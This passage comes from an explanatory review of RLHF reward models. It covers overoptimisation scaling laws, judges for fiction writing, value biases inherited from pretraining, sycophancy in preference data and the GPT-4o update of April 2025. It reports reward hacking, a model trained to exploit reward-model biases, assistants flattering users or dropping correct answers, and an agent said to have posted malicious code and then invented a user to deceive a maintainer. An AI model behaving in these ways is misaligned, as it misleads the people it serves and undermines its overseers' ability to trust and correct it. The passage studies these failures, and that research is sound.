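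| Test | Pairs | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, same period as the training papers | 1,000 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR, a machine learning conference | 611 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Online attention, as measured by Altmetric | 599 | 78.1 | 86.3 |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0 | 70.6 |

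All the training papers dated from 2024 or earlier, so the 2025 result shows that the model had learned more than which older papers became famous. The improvement also held for papers that appeared after the underlying language model was released.

To test transfer between fields, the team trained another copy on computer science alone. Its accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics. These gains are about two-fifths and one-third, respectively, of those from training on all fields. On the biology preprints, the improvement was nine more correct pairs out of 160. Some of what the model learned therefore applies across fields, but much of its skill was specific to the fields it trained on.

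### Is popularity a measure of quality?

Tong and colleagues defend using citations with an argument from the philosopher David Hume, who held that a standard of taste can come from the joint verdict of qualified judges. Researchers who cite a paper are better qualified to judge it than Reddit users are to judge fiction, and a citation usually means that somebody found the work useful.

Papers also attract citations because their authors are well known or their topic is fashionable. The team checked for this with pairs linked to the same researcher and matched by subfield and publication date, and with other pairs on closely related topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the model learned more than which authors, institutions or broad topics are popular. However, fashions within a narrow topic could have helped it.

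In one example, the model's reasoning reads more like a forecast than a review. It had to choose between a paper on an optimisation algorithm and one on generating training data. It correctly picked the algorithm paper, partly because it reasoned that such methods stay useful for longer in a fast-moving field. It could not have judged from an abstract whether either paper's results were right, so a well-written abstract reporting a false result could score highly.

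The conference reviews are the best evidence that the model learned about more than popularity, because reviewers read the paper and judge it deliberately. But the team took papers from the top and bottom tenths by average score and favoured those on which reviewers agreed, so the differences were large and the model already scored 76.8% before training. A harder test would pair papers that reviewers admired but few people cited with papers that reviewers disliked but many people cited. If the model rated the highly cited papers higher, it would have learned to predict popularity.

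### How accurate could a reward model be?

A reward model cannot match every choice if the people making the choices disagree. According to *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), earlier projects reported agreement of 73% to 76%. The highest accuracy a reward model can reach can be above the agreement rate.

For each pair, let p be the share of people who prefer the more popular output. The best a reward model can do is always pick that output, which matches a randomly chosen person with probability p. Two randomly chosen people agree if both prefer the popular output or both prefer the other one. Averaging over all pairs gives:

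highest possible accuracy = average of p

agreement between people = average of p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose two people agree on 73% of pairs, on average. If opinion divides in the same proportion on every pair, 84% of people prefer the more popular answer each time, so a perfect reward model would score 84%. If people are instead unanimous on 46% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, a perfect reward model would score 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 73%. Every other mixture gives a limit between these two. A reward model that scores 78% could therefore have reached its limit or have several points left to gain, and you can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

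Pooling many people's choices raises the limit on a reward model's accuracy, because a majority is easier to predict than an individual. LitBench compares its reward models with vote totals and drops close results, so the limit there should be well above the usual agreement rate. The online study counted individual workers' choices, so if the workers were divided, even a reward model that always predicted the majority might not have scored far above 57%.

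WritingPreferenceBench requires two of three annotators to agree, but this removes little disagreement, since two of any three people will prefer the same text unless there are ties. Still, noisy labels cannot explain why most of the models did so badly. If the labels were mostly noise, no model could have predicted 81.8% of them, even with some help from the length of the texts.

Errors in the training labels do less damage. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reports that swapping the winner and loser in some training pairs had little effect on accuracy. A prediction counts as correct if the model gives the preferred output more than a 50% probability, so noise can make a reward model much less confident without changing which output it ranks higher.

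If readers are evenly split between two stories, a good reward model should score them about the same. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that existing reward models gave two answers scores about as far apart when annotators disagreed about which was better as when they agreed. This happened even when the reward model had trained on every annotator's label. Training a policy on those scores would push it firmly towards one side's taste.

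Some seemingly personal preferences are also easier to predict than one might expect. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write one answer that met a particular user's wishes and another that deliberately ignored them. Most reward models chose the answer that met the wishes 60% to 75% of the time without being told anything about the user, partly because many of those wishes are widely shared. Human reviewers also rated the answers that ignored the wishes slightly lower for accuracy and helpfulness, so the pairs did not completely isolate personal taste.

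### What do reward models respond to?

A reward model's accuracy does not show which features of a text it relies on. To look for these features, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in a model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

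Across ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, the reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The team found the same difference in the probabilities that the pretrained models assigned to these words before any preference training.

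They then trained their own reward models on identical data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then a version built on Qwen differed from both. Eisenstein and colleagues had already shown that reward models from different pretraining runs disagree about new answers. Christian and colleagues add that some of this disagreement is systematic and concerns values. If the bias extends to longer texts, a Gemma-based reward model might prefer a story about friendship where a Llama-based one prefers a story about independence, although the people who supplied the comparisons had no such preference.

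A language model may already have much of what a reward model needs before it is trained on comparisons. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested how well a model's internal activations distinguish good answers from bad ones on several dimensions, including harmlessness. A Llama model with ordinary instruction training scored 75.2%, and a reward model trained from it on a large set of comparisons scored 79.6%. No reward model ranked near the top on every dimension, so one with a high average can still be weak on the quality that matters for a particular task.

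Other researchers break the activations down further with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features that people can often interpret. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model so that a developer can trace each score to a small number of features. *SAFER* (2025) uses the method to find features related to safety, then uses them to choose which training comparisons to alter or clean up. The same technique could help show whether a reward model for fiction gave a story a high score because of its characters and imagery or because of the kind of surprise ending that Reddit readers vote for.

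## What happens when a model is trained hard against a learned reward?

Even a good reward model for stories gets about a fifth of its choices wrong, and training pushes the policy towards whatever gets a high score, including outputs that are scored highly by mistake. The policy usually still improves at first. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. This happened in the 2020 experiments on Reddit summaries.

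In mathematics, a developer can catch the decline by checking the policy's answers with a verifier and stopping training when fewer are correct. Stories have no verifier, so the developer can either watch the learned reward, which keeps rising during the decline, or pay people to read new stories at every stage of training.

### A reward model in place of people

Tracing the whole rise and fall with human judges would be expensive, because successive versions of a policy differ so little that telling them apart takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.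 They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues plotted it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and found a formula for each optimisation method. The constants a and b are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods. The last two columns follow from the formulas by calculus.

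| Method | Gold score at distance d | Distance at the peak | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d × (a − b × d) | a / 2b | a² / 4b |
| Reinforcement learning | d × (a − b × log d) | e^(a/b − 1) | b × e^(a/b − 1) |

In both formulas, a sets how fast the gold score rises and b sets how strongly the decline counteracts that rise. Best-of-n loses its entire gain at twice the distance of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times the distance of its own. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts per prompt, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

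Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus equally variable random noise. An answer that scores 2 points above average will, on average, be only 1 point better than average, because half of its advantage comes from noise. This error slows the rise in true reward, which affects a. But if the noise is well-behaved, more optimisation would always help a little, so such noise can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, and so most of b, to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, such as much longer ones.

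Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same distance.

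Surprisingly, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy as policies trained without one, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Their experiment leaves out the error that arises when judges' choices differ from what people want. The simulated gripper that fooled its judges in 2017 would have scored well with a gold model trained on their choices. The gold model and the smaller reward models were also all built on GPT-3. Models with similar origins may share mistakes, which would make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

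### How much optimisation can the comparisons support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Their upper limit on the improvement in true reward is

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The limit has two parts because two things can run out. A policy that has moved only K from its starting point cannot have gained more than σ√(2K), however good its information. And M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of that many answers is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) better than average.

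Because of the logarithm, collecting more comparisons raises the data limit slowly. If every answer suits every prompt (p = 1), going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 38%. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the comparisons can't support further gains, and moving the policy further risks overoptimisation.

The derivation assumes that comparisons give no information about answers nobody compared, which is too pessimistic for a language model that has learned general features of good writing. The formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results when Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and learned reward models of up to 4 billion.

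DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences to measure quality and found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

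Collecting new comparisons during training also helps. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from four to eight. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that in later experiments, retraining the reward model slowed overoptimisation, but each new round helped less than the one before.

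### Training writers against judges of fiction

Raychev and colleagues applied Gao's design to creative writing in October 2026. They trained their gold model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the Reddit votes for 21,000 LitBench pairs. They then used it to label roughly 22,000 other pairs, and trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on those.

Some were reasoning judges, trained by reinforcement learning. Others were direct judges, which give only a verdict and were trained to imitate the gold model's labels. The reasoning judges had been more accurate at every size on fixed pairs of human-written stories.

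The team then used the judges to train story-writing policies by online DPO. The judge compared each pair of stories in both orders, and the trainer discarded the pair if the two verdicts conflicted. Every ten training steps, the gold model compared the policy's stories with those of other versions, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings.

In seven of the eight combinations of policy and judge size tested, training with the direct judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating.

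| Policy size | Judge size | Direct judge's lead at the peak (Elo points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, so the gold model would prefer the direct judge's policy about 67% of the time. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero, but the intervals only reflect chance in the stored comparisons. Each policy was trained once, so nobody knows how much the ratings would change if the team repeated the training.

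Policies trained by reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling an average of 130 points from their peak by the end of training, compared with 60 for policies trained by direct judges. In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. By those ratings, the gold model would prefer the earlier version's stories about 85% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972. (The two scales are separate, so only changes within each are meaningful.) The judge would therefore have preferred the later version about 72% of the time, and a developer who saw only its verdicts would have kept training.

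That run's final rating is less certain than the fall. Ten steps before the end, the policy's rating was still 577. Over the same ten steps, the rating of a policy trained by an untrained reasoning judge rose from 414 to 542. Single ratings evidently move by about 100 points, much less than the fall from 803.

A more accurate reasoning judge did not always train a better policy. The team saved one reasoning judge at several points during its training, and the version that agreed with the gold model 79.2% of the time trained a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3% of the time. Larger judges generally helped. Direct judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters trained the 4-billion-parameter policy to higher ratings than a 4-billion-parameter judge did, which fits Gao's finding that larger reward models delay the decline.

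### Did the direct judges really train better writers?

All these ratings come from a gold model that only approximates people's taste. Its ratings matched Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Nobody measured how often they match people's judgments of stories by a heavily trained policy, where a learned judge is most likely to be wrong.

The comparison may also favour the direct judges, because the gold model gives verdicts without reasoning and learned by imitation, as they did. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family. If the gold model and the direct judges share some quirk, a policy that exploits it will score well with both. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility. They also note that the two kinds of judge differ in how they learned as well as in whether they reason, so the experiment can't show that reasoning is the cause.

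A small check with a different judge, a much larger Qwen3 model, was inconclusive. It picked the story from the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons. That total includes 17 of the 40 comparisons where the judges used in training had 4 billion parameters, and 25 of the 40 where they had 14 billion.

A policy could also get a high gold rating despite an obvious fault. At the peak of one run with a direct judge, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. A judge that sees only two stories for one prompt cannot detect that the stories for other prompts begin the same way, though a person who read ten of them would notice at once.

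It is better established that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well it will train a policy. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes on different pairs, and mistakes on some pairs affect the policy much more than mistakes on others.

### Reward errors that do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which mistakes matter in reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their analysis, training changes a number called the logit, which determines how likely an answer is, at the rate

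probability of the answer × (its reward − the policy's current average reward)

A wrong reward is usually harmless if it is below the average reward, since training makes the answer less likely either way. It also has little effect if the policy rarely writes the answer.

Some reward model errors even help training. Suppose a policy writes an excellent story 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and a bad one otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.62. The logit of the mediocre story grows at a rate of 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.28, and that of the excellent story at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, about 18 times more slowly. The policy soon writes the mediocre story nearly every time, and its average reward approaches 0.8. Progress then almost stops, because the excellent story is very rare and only slightly better than average. If the reward model had wrongly scored the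 mediocre story at −1, only the excellent story would have been above average, and training would have made it more likely from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. By the same mechanism, giving a bad answer an undeserved middling reward can slow the policy's improvement, even though the best answer still scores higher.

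The proofs cover a single prompt and a much simpler policy than a language model. They also don't make overoptimisation less of a concern, because the result about rare answers holds only for a limited amount of training. For the result to hold over longer training, the answer has to be exponentially rarer. Heavy optimisation can eventually bring out strange answers that the policy almost never wrote at the start.

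To test the theory on real models, the team trained four small language models against 13 reward models each, with another reward model as the gold standard. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes in which the worse answer still scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure was usually better at predicting which reward models would improve the policy most, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. These were scalar reward models used in reinforcement learning, so the theory doesn't directly explain the online DPO results for stories. Both studies suggest that a developer can't tell how good a reward model is without training a policy against it.

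### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

A policy can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes even if its training data never describes reward models. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Anthropic researchers Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the data does describe them, repeating an experiment from earlier that year on Llama 3.3 70B. They first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers with film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then used DPO to reward answers that exploited most of these biases, excluding every example that involved any of five chosen biases. Afterwards the model exploited those five more often as well.

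Training on the high-scoring answers without the low-scoring ones for contrast did not generalise to the five biases in this way. The comparisons therefore seem to have taught the model something more general than a list of habits, perhaps to do whatever reward models score highly. But the documents had already described all the biases, so the model did not have to discover any. The reward was also another language model's count of the biases exploited, not the output of a reward model trained on people's choices. The experiment shows that a model can acquire this general aim when researchers try to instil it, but not whether ordinary preference training would have the same effect.

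### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments with robots and Atari games, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He said there is a high risk of AI systems taking over within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who spoke alongside him, called RLHF a temporary fix because it gives an AI an incentive to score highly but doesn't teach it to help people.

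The experiments above directly support one part of this, that a policy can keep earning higher scores while its work gets worse. Larger reward models and fresh comparisons delayed the decline in those experiments but did not prevent it, which is consistent with Christiano's view of partial remedies. In an interview that month, summarised in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expected better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

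*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model does something its designers did not intend and scores highly for it, from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score highly and acts on that. The declining story writer is an example of reward hacking, and nothing in its training record shows reward-seeking. The Llama model comes closer to reward-seeking, but only after researchers had taught it about reward models and rewarded it for exploiting them.

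None of this measures the risk of a takeover, which also depends on what future systems can do and how well people can contain them. Christiano's example was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that posted malicious code during a safety evaluation, then created a false user to persuade the software's maintainer to accept it. Field doesn't say what in the agent's training led to this, so we can't attribute it to human comparisons. The models in Gao's experiments were too weak to deceive anyone deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their formulas might not hold once a policy could actively manipulate the model that scores it.

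## What else do people's comparisons teach a model?

Because a comparison doesn't record why a judge preferred an output, a reward model can learn to give higher scores for length or for agreeing with the user. Training then makes the AI's answers longer and more likely to agree with the user, even though the developer didn't ask for either and many judges would deny wanting them.

### Length and formatting

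Length is the easiest of these traits to measure. In the 2020 experiments on Reddit summaries, it accounted for about a quarter of the trained model's lead over human writers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, reports that most of the increase in reward during RLHF came from longer answers in the three settings studied. Training on a reward that depended only on length reproduced most of RLHF's measured improvement over supervised fine-tuning. This casts doubt on the tests as well as the training, because a judge that favours long answers can give a model a higher score just for writing more.

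Some tests now correct for length. AlpacaEval 2 fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as one factor, and estimates which answer would have won if both had been equally long. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, length and formatting explained about 7% of chat training's lead over maths training on Arena-Hard, well below the quarter found for Reddit summaries. But the models, tasks and judges were all different, so the lower figure doesn't show that the bias has weakened.

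Correcting the score this way does not change the model itself. The chat-trained model still wrote answers about two-thirds longer than the maths-trained one. The correction can also hide real improvement, since some answers are longer because they explain more. And it adjusts only for the features somebody chose to include, so a model can still get undeserved credit for a confident tone. Developers can instead balance the comparisons before training, though this works only for traits they have thought to measure. The LitBench team, for example, removed pairs of stories until length no longer predicted the winner.

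### Do judges favour agreement?

Sycophancy is harder to correct for. A program can count words, but it cannot easily tell whether the user deserved to be agreed with.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. Developers had trained all five on human feedback, but the tests could not show that the feedback caused this behaviour because they included no matching assistants trained another way.

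The team therefore examined the comparisons themselves. It took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, and had GPT-4 describe each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. It then predicted the judges' choices from these descriptions:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they don't differ. The weights α show how much each feature matters when the others are equal. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a reward built from named features. It predicted 71.3% of the choices held back for testing, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

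No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, and it conflicts with matching the user's beliefs only when the user is wrong.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at that conflict more closely. They counted agreement as sycophantic only if the context called for correction or resistance. A language model graded how strongly each answer endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim was valid, across 41,783 interactions from three datasets. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

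| Dataset | Who chose | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, when the answers differed, judges chose the more agreeable one 59% of the time, and some of those choices were correct because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that judges generally prefer flattery and models learn it from them.

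The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims is hard to reconcile with this mild conclusion, because it is the largest number in the table and occurs where agreement does the most harm. A mild overall preference could also mislead a reward model. If most users in the data are right, people have good reason to prefer responses that agree with them. A reward model may then favour agreement on new topics where it cannot distinguish right claims from wrong ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility, but they didn't train any models on the three datasets, so the size of the effect is unknown.

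### How training enlarges a small preference

Shapira and colleagues prove how a trait's frequency changes under the KL-penalised objective. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, because they multiply the reward by β and the formulas here divide by it. A large β in their paper therefore means strong optimisation.

Let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The exact solution gives each answer a weight of exp(r(y)/β) and divides by Z, the average weight over the starting model's answers. The new frequency of agreement is therefore the average of g times the weight, divided by Z. Subtracting the old frequency, which is the average of g, leaves

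change in frequency = Cov(g(y), exp(r(y)/β)) / Z

The covariance is also taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers have more weight on average than the others, and training makes the model agree more often only in that case.

Suppose 40% of a model's answers agree with a false belief and earn a reward of 1, while the other 60% correct it and earn 0.5.

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | Weight, β = 1 | New share | Weight, β = 0.25 | New share |
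|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 40% | 1 | 2.72 | 52% | 54.6 | 83% |
| Corrects | 60% | 0.5 | 1.65 | 48% | 7.39 | 17% |

With β = 1, the covariance is 0.257 and Z is 2.08, so agreement rises by 12 percentage points. The reward model's preference is modest, since a reward difference of 0.5 corresponds to choosing the agreeing answer 62% of the time. But with a weaker KL penalty, β = 0.25, the same difference raises agreement by 43 points.

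The size of the change also depends on how often the model agrees with the false belief before training. If 1% of its answers did, the same training with β = 0.25 would raise the share to just 7%. Shapira and colleagues note that a model whose answer hardly depends on the user's stance is largely protected from this effect.

More optimisation can reduce agreement. Suppose agreeing answers always get a reward of 1, while 95% of corrections get 0 and the other 5% are good enough to get 3. Agreeing answers have the higher average reward, and with β = 1 their share rises from 40% to 48%. Optimising harder, with β = 0.25, gives the rare excellent corrections so much weight that agreement falls below 1%. This assumes that training finds those corrections and that they deserve their high scores. The overoptimisation experiments give reason to doubt the second assumption, because very high scores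 are often mistakes.

The theorem takes the reward as given, so Shapira and colleagues also ask which comparisons produce a reward that favours agreement. Only pairs that compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one matter. For each such pair, the log-odds that judges choose the agreeing answer are log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that they choose it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the judges' choices, agreeing answers receive a higher average reward exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

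A reward model can therefore score corrections higher on average even when judges choose agreement more often, because a few corrections that nearly everybody prefers can outweigh many narrow wins for agreement. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs and 1% of the time in the rest. Judges choose it 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

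### Testing the chain from judges to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. The supportive answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, and the larger reward models did no better than the small one.

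On most questions, these reward models scored the correction higher. The 30% to 40% may also overstate how often they rewarded agreement with a mistake. Instructions to be supportive can make an answer warmer and more assertive, and a reward model may score it higher for its tone rather than its agreement. Not every question contained a mistake either. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

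Shapira and colleagues split the questions by whether agreeing answers had the higher average score, then applied best-of-n sampling to a different model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. They also compared a model after supervised fine-tuning with a version that had gone through PPO. The PPO version was more sycophantic over the whole set of questions, though this comparison involves only one pair of models.

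Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with the reward model behind Claude 2, which learned helpfulness from human judgements and harmlessness from AI judgements. Best-of-n sampling with this reward model reduced how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but reinforcement learning against it increased how often this happened. The two tests used different starting models and prompts, and by the theorem either difference can reverse the direction of the effect.

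They also showed that the reward model had information about truthfulness that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. They began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, then had the reward model score the responses as usual. Best-of-n sampling using these scores gave consistently less sycophantic responses than using the ordinary scores.

A last test used 266 common misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model preferred a persuasive defence of the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred the correction, but on the hardest misconceptions it chose the false answer 45% of the time. Human judges also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The false answers were unusually strong because the team had used another reward model to select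 each one from 4,096 attempts. The reward model may also have preferred the defences to the bare corrections partly because only the defences included an explanation.

Based on their theorem, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.5, and agreement stays at 40% whatever the value of β. The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the starting model already had. It also requires a detector that recognises both the agreement and the false belief, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not train a model with this penalty.

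### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". For example, if one reward scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement and a second scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction, their sum favours agreement by 0.2.

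Unlike the comparisons in the earlier experiments, a thumbs-up rates one answer on its own and usually comes from the person who asked the question. InstructGPT's labellers judged answers to other people's requests, following written instructions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training makes a model more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. A person with a mistaken belief will tend to think an answer that agrees with it is correct. The large gap for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where users judge answers to their own prompts, fits the conjecture. But the support is weak, because the overall gap is slightly larger in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers only play the user.

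The failure also differed from ordinary overoptimisation, in which the reward rises while judges like the outputs less. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went with the users' response. More ratings of the same kind would only have supported that decision. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. People can like each answer as they read it and still be worse off for taking advice from a model that flatters them.

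OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a version trained without the thumbs-up reward. The episode is therefore evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, but not of how much it contributes.

### Sycophancy without human judges, and without training

AI judges can introduce the same problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy, but the criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using judges that applied such criteria.

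The average rate of inappropriate agreement was 39.9% after training for 20 of these values, 36.9% after training for their opposites, and 37.9% with a neutral judge. The effect is small, but emphasising a value produced more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it in all 20 pairs. However, the team had deliberately chosen values likely to cause trouble, and a random selection produced effects in both directions.

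Some sycophancy appears only when the model is in use. The same team gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. An unrelated person's profile had little effect. Training may have made the models sensitive to profiles, but sycophancy measured in a product with a memory feature also includes the effect of the memory.

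### When one round of training follows another

Developers often update a released model with new feedback, and small changes can add up over several updates. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, one round of training with β = 1 raised agreement from 40% to 52%. If each later round starts from the latest model and measures the KL penalty from there, agreement rises to 64%, then 75%, then 83%. Four rounds with β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round with β = 0.25, because each round's penalty counts only the distance the model moves in that round.

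Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, observed something similar with DPO. They first gave a small Qwen model a trait, such as superstitious optimism. In each later round, they marked the latest model's answers as better than the original model's and trained on those pairs. The trait often grew to an extreme when each round continued from the latest model, but it mostly stayed the same or faded when each round started again from the original model.

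The researchers labelled the newest model's answers as the winners without using a judge, so the experiment shows what would happen if users always preferred the newest version. Real users would presumably stop preferring it at some point, as ChatGPT's users did when they complained about GPT-4o. Repeated supervised fine-tuning on a model's own outputs rarely strengthened a trait, so the growth of traits depended on contrasting the two models' answers and on never going back to the original model.

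### Were the models sycophantic before anyone compared their answers?

The evidence conflicts on whether pretraining already makes a model agree with whoever it is talking to. If it does, less of this tendency comes from the comparisons.

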